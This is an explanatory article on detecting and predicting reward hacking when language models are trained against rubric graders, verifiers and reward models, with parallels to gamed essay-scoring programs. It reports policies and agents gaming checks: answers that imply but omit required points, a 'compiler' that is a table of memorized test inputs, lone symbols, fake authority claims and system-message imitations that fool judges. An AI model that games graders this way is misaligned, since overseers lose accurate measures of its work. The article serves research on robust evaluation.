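Agreement correctly ranked these two verifiers, but it was a poor guide to how many new credits would be false. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about a tenth of its judgments of the starting policy's medical answers. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected almost two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's new credits. The rise matters more than the starting level because answers vary from sample to sample, so an error-prone verifier will newly credit some criteria by mistake even if the policy has learned nothing.

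The panel's score for the medical policy trained against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy's score on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not use in training, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that level. When trained against GPT-4o-mini, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores than the smaller policy, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

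The panel is a different judge from gpt-oss-120b, but not clearly a better one. Against the verdicts of medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

To see how the verifiers went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 false credits, and another model sorted the descriptions. About a third of the credits went to answers that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. Another third went to answers that implied the required statement but never made it. The rest went to answers that were on the right topic but lacked the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of the three error types were nearly the same.

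Calling three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and calculated how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training score was still rising or had levelled off. The signal can suggest when to stop training, but it can't be used to find what the rubric omits.

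### When the rubric is the problem

The researchers looked for such omissions by asking the same panel to compare the trained gpt-oss-120b medical policy with the starting policy, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 less factually correct, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

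The rubrics help explain this. Criteria for including desired content carried 90.2% of their weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while they went from meeting 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the weighting caused the decline. The panel's preference also depends partly on its instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. A developer who wanted exhaustive answers could reasonably give completeness more weight, so an audit has to begin by stating the target.

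HealthBench would not have revealed this loss. The same policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.32, but when the panel rated its HealthBench answers without a rubric, they were 0.24 points worse overall than the starting policy's. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance because its rubrics give 76% of their weight to content that should be present.

The carry-over index can separate the two kinds of loss. Suppose the training score rises by 1.0 standard deviations, the panel's score with the same rubric by 0.6, and its score without the rubric by 0.3. The overall index is 0.7, of which 0.4 comes from the verifier's errors and 0.3 from the rubric's omissions.

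Verifier errors resemble coaching because they make the result for an individual criterion misleading. Omissions in the rubric resemble reallocation because the total score can misrepresent overall quality even when the verdict on every criterion is right, as when pupils really do get better at arithmetic.

The analogy is imperfect. A pupil who doubles 3:4:5 writes down the right answer, so a more careful marker would still give full marks. But a verifier that credits a missing explanation has made a mistake that a stronger verifier can often correct. Reallocation also comes from a shortage of lesson time, which a policy does not face in most of what it learns. The additions that met more criteria may themselves have introduced errors and padding. If so, heavier penalties for false claims could reduce the harm without giving up much completeness.

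### Hiding part of the rubric at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a less predictable rubric is harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to a separate benchmark with its own prompts and criteria. The researchers used Sonnet only for the audit because it costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

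When the 8B policy trained on the full medical rubrics, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The gap would have stayed constant if one judge were simply more generous by a fixed amount, so the widening is the sign of reward hacking. The overclaim fraction measures the share of criteria that the training judge credits and Sonnet rejects. At step 600 it was 41.5% for desirable content on the medical benchmark. The opposite disagreement occurred on only 2.5% of criteria, so nearly all the errors raised the policy's score.

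At every training step, rubric dropout randomly chooses part of each rubric to remove from the reward. All 16 answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could get a higher reward just for having easier criteria. The table shows Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
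|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout gave a higher score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and reduced the overclaim fraction in all 12. However, the medical gains are small, and Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. They repeated the 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, the second no better than training on the full rubric. The science gains for the 8B policy are more than twice the 3.1-point difference between those runs, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

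Dropout slowed the hacking without preventing it. In science, the 8B policy's score fell by 21.5 points after its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half the criteria hidden. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8, so a developer who used an audit to stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout. Hiding about 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none, possibly because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

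The method resembles Neal's proposal for a school test with unpredictable formats, since no single criterion is guaranteed to apply. It also avoids the practical problems that led Koretz and Béguin to reject a completely unpredictable test. Nobody has to write new criteria, and scores from different steps remain comparable because the judge still grades the full rubric at every step.

But Neal's test would contain new questions, whereas dropout keeps drawing from the same list of criteria. Over many steps, the policy trains on all of them and nothing else. Dropout can therefore discourage a trick that satisfies one criterion, but it cannot penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that act during training, and proposes repairing the rubric beforehand.

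Repetition weakens dropout too. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which improved Sonnet's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest improvement was for the 4B medical policy, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

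### Withheld criteria as content audits

A content audit needs criteria that never affect the reward. Criteria hidden by dropout don't qualify, because each one counts toward the reward at other steps. A developer could instead withhold a fifth of each rubric's criteria from the reward throughout training, but still have the judge grade every answer on the full rubric. The carry-over index then compares the gain on the training criteria with the gain on the withheld ones.

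This design avoids the worst difficulty of the school version, which is that audit questions added late have no baseline. A developer who has kept the starting policy can wait to see what the trained policy exploits, write audit criteria aimed at that, and then grade the starting policy's answers on them to get a baseline. The New York audits were so unreliable because each pupil answered few audit questions. That is less of a problem here, because the developer needs only the policy's average and can measure it on thousands of answers.

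Withholding criteria at random would make a weak audit. Some would closely match criteria still in use, so the gains would carry over almost automatically. One possible remedy, based on Yang and colleagues' blocks, is to withhold all the criteria that express one requirement. A random fifth would also have the same bias as the whole rubric. If 90% of the weight is for content that should be present, the withheld part will barely detect false claims or padding, so the developer has to write criteria specifically for those.

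The closest working example is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database, and tests they could run as often as they liked. These visible tests checked each feature separately, while a withheld set checked combinations of features that the task description also required. *SpecBench* defines reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. The agents searched for programs that passed the visible tests, without any further training.

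All agents passed nearly all visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the withheld tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One program, presented as a compiler, was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. More search did not reliably shrink the gap, and the worst gaps grew in several settings.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because combining features is more difficult than building them one at a time. Even a program written in good faith will do worse on the withheld tests if it is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues answer that a faithful program would pass both sets, and their reference programs do. This shows that the withheld tests are fair, but not that the two sets are equally hard. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect more exploitation or less skill. The New York audits left a similar doubt about difficulty. A useful control would be to run agents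 that see the task description but not the visible tests.

Withheld tests can also miss exploitation. *EvilGenie* (2025), another study of coding agents, found three cases in which Claude Code passed both the visible and the withheld tests with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The shortcut passed because the tests for that problem covered too narrow a range of inputs. The study found no other such case among its clearly specified problems, so withheld tests caught most of the hacks that passed the visible tests.

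### Reworded outputs as style audits

A style audit changes an output's style but not its content, then grades it again. The same grader gives both scores, so they are on the same scale. Suppose the starting policy's answers average 5.0, or 4.8 after rewording, and the trained policy's average 7.0, or 5.6 after rewording. The gain is 2.0 points on the original answers but only 0.8 on the reworded ones, so 60% of it depended on the wording. The starting policy's 0.2-point drop shows how much rewording lowers the score without any optimization.

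Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) showed in *reWordBench* that reward models can be very sensitive to such changes. They applied 28 transformations to the answer pairs in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, and tested ten leading reward models. In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The box was a recurring detail that made the right answer easier to pick, like the whole-number triangles in the Massachusetts test. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

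These tests used fixed pairs, not the outputs of a policy in training. But Wu and colleagues also checked whether a reward model that is less sensitive to wording makes a better target. They added a term to the training loss:

(score of answer − human score)² + α · (score of answer − score of its paraphrase)²

A larger α penalizes the reward model more for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On the original RewardBench pairs, the paraphrase-trained model was 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the standard one in all four categories, so a developer choosing by agreement would have picked the standard model. But when each model chose the best of 64 answers, or chose answers for further training, a language-model judge consistently preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices, which won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the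 paraphrases, so a bias toward certain wording could have contributed to the result.

Rewording can change an answer's meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses these transformations, acknowledges that some of the more natural ones may not fully preserve it. If a paraphrase drops a necessary qualification, the grader should lower the score. A style audit will also miss any exploit in an answer's content, such as a false claim that an expert has checked it, because paraphrasing leaves the claim in place.

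Changing the task instead of the wording can catch some of those exploits. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the right answer for each train, and an ordinary verifier accepted the list. The paper's method checks the same output again on a logically equivalent puzzle, such as one where the trains have new names. A rule still works there, but a list of the old names does not. In controlled training runs, models learned these shortcuts when rewarded by the ordinary verifier, and the stricter one eliminated them. Once the stricter check supplies the reward, it is no longer an audit, so the developer needs another measure to find out what the policy learns to exploit next.

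## Can exploitable flaws be found before training?

An audit during training can detect exploitation only after it has begun. Developers would prefer to know before training which of a grader's errors a policy is likely to exploit. Testing companies faced a similar problem when they began scoring essays by computer, because candidates could learn what the programs rewarded.

### Essay-scoring programs and the 0.70 threshold

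Automated essay scoring dates from 1966, when a program called Project Essay Grade appeared. One of its best-known successors is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization that runs the GRE. ETS fits e-rater to thousands of essays scored by people so it can predict a new essay's score from features such as organization, grammar, spelling and vocabulary.

Testing companies approve automated scoring programs largely on their agreement with human raters. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual threshold as 0.70, either for the correlation or for quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the scores. The reasoning is that a program at 0.70 accounts for about half of the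 variation in human scores, since 0.7² is 0.49. Two other common rules are that the program's agreement with a human rater should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans, and that its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested the program by inviting people to fool it. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They read a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and then wrote essays they expected it to score too high or too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, also scored the 63 essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6.

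Of the 30 essays meant to get too high a score from e-rater, 26 did. Twenty of them beat the human score by at least a point, and three by three points or more. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, with or without light rewording. Other writers rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Writers found it harder to make e-rater score an essay too low, succeeding in 10 of 24 attempts.

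The two readers' scores for these essays correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. For ordinary GRE essays, *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 between e-rater and a human rater, about the same as between two human raters. That study used a later version of e-rater and different essay topics, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. But a program with e-rater's correlations on ordinary essays would easily pass the 0.70 threshold, and those correlations don't show how it would score essays written to fool it.

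Later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters, according to ETS's summary of the study. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) evaluated e-rater for the GRE and found that it met the agreement thresholds overall but scored some essays by test-takers in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. Because of such differences between groups, ETS decided to use e-rater only as a check. A person scores each essay, and if e-rater's score differs by more than half a point, a second person scores it too. The final score comes only from people, so fooling e-rater does little for a candidate beyond prompting a second human reading.

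Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became a prominent critic of these programs. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he says that advocates first justified automated scoring by how closely it reproduced human scores, and that this evidence proved insufficient. The BABEL Generator supports his criticism. It produces incoherent essays full of the features that the programs count, and Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that such essays can earn high scores from several of the programs. ETS researchers responded with a check that identifies BABEL essays. These essays exaggerate the practical risk to a school or university test, because a candidate cannot run a text generator in an exam room. They better represent the risk in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to produce any text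 that raises its score.

### Measuring how much a trick gains

Inviting experts to write deceptive essays is slow, and the results depend on their ingenuity. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) proposed a framework for assessing the risk of such deception before a scoring program is used, and demonstrated it on open-source programs that score short answers. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describe a method of this kind in an ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming Behavior*.

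The method starts with a set of real answers, which the program scores. A computer then alters every answer in a way that imitates a trick, such as repeating the whole text, and the program scores the altered answers. The measure of susceptibility is

score lift = average score after the change − average score before it

Nobody needs to mark the altered answers, because the change adds nothing that deserves credit. Any lift is therefore an error by the program.

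The patent gives results for three scoring programs on ten prompts. The researchers simulated three tricks, alone and in combination: repeating the answer up to two extra times, adding up to 30 words from the prompt, and adding up to 30 academic-sounding words. For one program, the best combination raised the average score by more than a point on four of the ten prompts. Repeating the answer twice raised its average score by only 0.18 points, so testing each trick separately could have made the program look much safer than it was. All three programs gave higher scores to answers with random words from the prompt added.

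With more tricks and more settings for each, there are soon too many combinations to test. The patent suggests search methods that keep modifying the most successful combinations, which amounts to a small optimization against the grader. The search covers only tricks that its designers thought of, but a policy in training can find others.

### Answers that differ by one flaw

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a comparable test for reward models. Each of its 1,203 pairs contains a sound answer and a flawed one. The 13 kinds of flaw fall into five categories: false or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answering a different question, and polished writing that hides an error.

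For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions on law and policy, along with sound answers, starting from legal benchmarks and examples written by language models. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so length does little to help a reward model tell them apart. The other 419 pairs came from a benchmark of misleading answers to general instructions.

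The table shows how often eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in the 967 test pairs, and each model's lowest result for any one kind of flaw.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Lowest result | Category of that flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 68% | 34% | Authority |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70% | 46% | Different question |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71% | 43% | Polished writing |
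| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 72% | 40% | Agreement with the user |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74% | 21% | Agreement with the user |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 80% | 61% | Reasoning |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 83% | 66% | Authority |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84% | 61% | Authority |

Five of the eight reward models did worse than random guessing on at least one kind of flaw. Some of these results could be chance, because most kinds have fewer than 100 test pairs. But when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2 chose the better answer only 21% of the time, which is too low to be chance. Its average accuracy was still higher than that of four other reward models, so a developer choosing among those five by average accuracy would have picked the one with the most serious weakness.

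Liu, Bo and colleagues also tried to remove the weaknesses without retraining. These reward models compute a score as r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, and w is a list of weights. For each weak area, the researchers took training pairs in which the reward model had preferred the flawed answer, and averaged the difference in h between the flawed and sound answers. This gives a direction associated with the flaw. They then changed the weights to

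w_new = w − αPw

Here Pw is the part of w that lies along the flaw directions, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, moving h along those directions no longer changes the score. In the weak areas it targeted, the edit raised the preference for sound answers by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for the better of two fine-tuning methods. These results are for fixed pairs, so they do not show how well an edited reward model would hold up as a training target.

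### What the grader accepts and what the policy tries

RewardHackBench and the simulated tricks both test the grader alone. They show which bad answers a grader would reward, such as those that leave out a caveat, but not whether a policy would ever produce such answers and earn the reward.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of verifiers for mathematics. They tested the verifiers on crude substitutes for an answer, including single symbols, random characters and unsupported claims of correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, accepted many of the substitutes, yet policies trained against it did not exploit them. A fine-tuned version of the same model was more accurate, but the policy trained against it did exploit it. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the verifier that was exploited,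 and testing on the substitutes would not have reliably identified the danger either.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) repeated the comparison with a different policy. On that policy's own answers, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally, the fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate and the original model was 93.3% accurate. But the fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a bare opening phrase on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Fine-tuning had apparently improved its verdicts on ordinary answers while making these two errors more common. In the paper's training runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three attempts and the original in one.

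### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues reason that reinforcement learning can strengthen a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They therefore use the pattern's exposure as their predictor, which is the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in each training step, 256 in their experiments, gives the expected number of rewarded answers per step. All exposures below are given as this per-step number.

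To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. They tracked 14 flawed patterns, including those from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' study.

The policy on its own produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts all 19. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern had each dose once. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily the judges accepted it.

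The researchers measured both rates before training. To find each judge's false-positive rate for a pattern, they showed it the pattern on 471 problems and recorded how often it accepted the pattern as correct. They also sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each level of difficulty, about 5% as many as the policy writes during one training run. A judge's size was a poor predictor of its weaknesses. Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, accepted a lone symbol on 85% of the problems, while xVerify, with 0.5 billion, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%.

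The 36 main runs covered seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Four judges each supervised three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three judges each supervised three runs on hard problems, and the last three runs used a policy without planted patterns. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of the policy's answers to a separate set of problems that followed the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks.

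Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one. It is calculated over the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Predictor | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produced the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
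| Judge's accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate has a high AUROC because many patterns never fooled the judge, and it correctly ranks those as harmless. It is much less useful for choosing among the patterns that do fool the judge. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency, but had the highest product of the two.

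The figure for accuracy is calculated on the assumption that policies will exploit the less accurate judges, so a value below 0.5 means that they tended to exploit the more accurate ones. Four judges are too few for this to be evidence that accuracy does harm, and no policy exploited xVerify, the most accurate of the four. But the judges' accuracies, all between 93% and 99%, were not useful for predicting which judges policies would exploit.

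The 12 runs came from three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six new starting policies with only two planted patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure would disagree with one of its two components, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Planted pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first? |
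|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of special authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| | | | | |
| Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Bare opening phrase | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| | | | | |
| Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Imitation of a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure gave the right pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone gave the wrong one in the four runs with the first two pairs, and frequency alone did so in the two runs with the third pair. These runs test the product directly, but they cover only two judges and three pairs of patterns.

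Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the relationship was approximately

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 · log(exposure)

With natural logarithms, an exposure of 2 gives step 138 and an exposure of 4 gives step 67, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time before exploitation begins. A simple explanation is that a pattern takes over after earning a certain number of rewards. That number is only approximate, since the exploited patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. In the six later runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but always earlier than the central estimate.

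### Why hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. Lyu and colleagues could compare hard and easy problems directly in 12 pairs of runs that shared a judge and starting policy. In seven of those pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems.

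The reason probably lies in how GRPO compares answers. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of 1.9. They accepted about 64% on easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7. Each successful exploit therefore changed the policy far more on hard problems, because few other answers in the group earned a reward.

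Rejected exploits matter too. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern with a 61% acceptance rate does far better than average when the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but slightly worse than average when it accepts 64%. Lyu and colleagues tried adding this comparison to the predictor. If p is how often the policy produces the pattern, f is the pattern's false-positive rate, and q₀ is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts, the new score is

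p(f − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mostly because it correctly ranked the high-exposure patterns on easy problems as less dangerous.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty might not be the only cause. The difference in advantage remained within problems from one source, but the researchers did not train separately on each source. If the explanation is right, a developer should measure exposure on problems as hard as those in training, and expect the greatest risk where the policy seldom earns an honest reward.

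### Closing one loophole

A developer who identifies the most exposed pattern could make the grader reject it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this repair in four runs. In two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, and the policy exploited another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which gave no protection because the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original runs.

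Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, so producing the pattern gave little advantage.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs of patterns in the table above, the second pattern later replaced the first. Once most answers in a group follow the first pattern, the average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can spread. In all six runs where a second pattern emerged, its false-positive rate was higher than the first one's. A developer therefore needs exposure to find the likely first exploit and the false-positive rate to find what might replace it. A pattern can also disappear before it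 takes over. In one run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, and the first exploit remained dominant.

### Patterns that accompany good answers

Exposure treats the policy's starting habits as fixed, but some flawed patterns become more common early in training for other reasons. Wang and colleagues studied this using the planted flaws described earlier, where a judge adds a bonus for a feature such as self-praise. They distinguished discoverability (how soon the policy begins to exploit a flaw) from exploitability (how fast the exploitation then grows).

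To explain discoverability, they looked at answers from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation had begun, and calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers)

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus. The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

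| Task and planted flaw | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions, a particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical, phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Policies generally exploited a flaw sooner when its feature was more common in good answers, plausibly because training rewards those answers for their quality and strengthens the feature too. When the feature is more common in poor answers, the reward for quality discourages it. Wang and colleagues found that policies exploited the flaws in the same order when the bonus was smaller or larger, although a larger bonus led to earlier exploitation. Six runs with one 4-billion-parameter policy are too few to establish a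 general rule, and the odds ratio used data from early training. A developer could calculate it from the starting policy's answers instead, but would have to check that it still predicted the order.

The policy did not exploit two of the planted flaws. Wang and colleagues suspect that these flaws involved features too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure.

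Exploitation usually spread quickly once it began, except when the flaw was a preference for a particular format. To find out why, Wang and colleagues directly asked the original policy to produce each feature. It succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for certain words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% for the format. The policy could exploit that flaw only as fast as it learned to produce the format reliably. Increasing the bonus did not help, as the share of high-scoring answers with the format still took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. A more capable policy might not have this difficulty, so a flaw that spreads slowly in a test with a small model could spread faster in a larger one.

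### Flaws that are not on the list

Lyu and colleagues could measure exposure because they knew which 14 patterns to look for, and those patterns are crude enough for simple rules to detect. To calculate the exposure of the deceptive answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b, a developer would first have had to think of that strategy. Some newer judges already reject the crude patterns. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5% of problems, and Lyu and colleagues did not train against it because they expected no exploitation.

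Planting the patterns may also have made them easier to predict. Without planting, the policy did not exploit any of them within 300 steps, even against the most vulnerable judge. Natural flaws may start from much lower rates and grow over much longer runs. If the relationship between exposure and time held, a pattern with an exposure of 0.1, or one rewarded answer every ten steps, would take over after about 3,000 steps. This estimate extends far beyond the range of the data, but if it is roughly right, 4,000 sampled answers are too few to rule out a takeover in a long run, because a pattern absent from them could still have an exposure of up to 0.19.

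A list of known tricks also becomes outdated, as Pearson found with its English test for people who want to study, work or settle abroad. Some candidates try to fool the automated scorer by memorizing impressive-sounding essay templates with gaps for the topic. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe a detector that compares essays with a list of known templates. On 106 test essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and none of the others.

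After the first version of the detector came into use, the detection rate fell steadily. Recent essays and discussions on social media showed that candidates had switched to new templates. Each update to the detector raised the rate, but it fell again as word spread that the "algorithm" had changed. Samant and colleagues found it encouraging that online advice increasingly tells candidates that a template alone will not earn a high score, and that they need to address the question and write correct English.

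## When can the audit itself be trusted?

An audit can fail in much the same ways as the grader it checks. The auditor may make the same errors as the grader, developers may start optimizing for the audit score, and a result from one training run may not hold for another.

### Auditors that share the grader's errors

Liu and colleagues' policies deceived the reference judge as well as the judges that trained them. A common safeguard is to use judges from different companies and check that they agree. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used two such judges to measure how often AI agents cheat when building predictive models. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, each row of data came from an entity, such as a user or a device, and about 40% of the variation in the target came from an offset unique to that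 entity. The public test set had the same entities as the training data, so an agent could look up their offsets. This failed on the hidden test set, which had new entities.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 examined the record of each run and decided whether the submitted solution was reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.872. People also labeled 31 runs, which the researchers chose to favor difficult cases, especially those where the two judges disagreed. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs, or 76%.

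We can't estimate the judges' overall accuracy from this sample, because we don't know how common such difficult runs are. If they made up a tenth of all runs and the judges were right about 99% of the others, overall accuracy would be about 97%. If they made up half and the judges were right about 90% of the others, it would be 83%. Both figures are compatible with 93.6% agreement.

The sample shows that two judges can agree and still be wrong. They agreed on 23 of the 25 runs, but the human label contradicted both of them in five of those 23. If their errors had been independent, we would expect both to be wrong in only one or two of the 25. Some excess is unsurprising because hard cases tend to mislead every judge, but those are the cases where a developer most needs an independent check.

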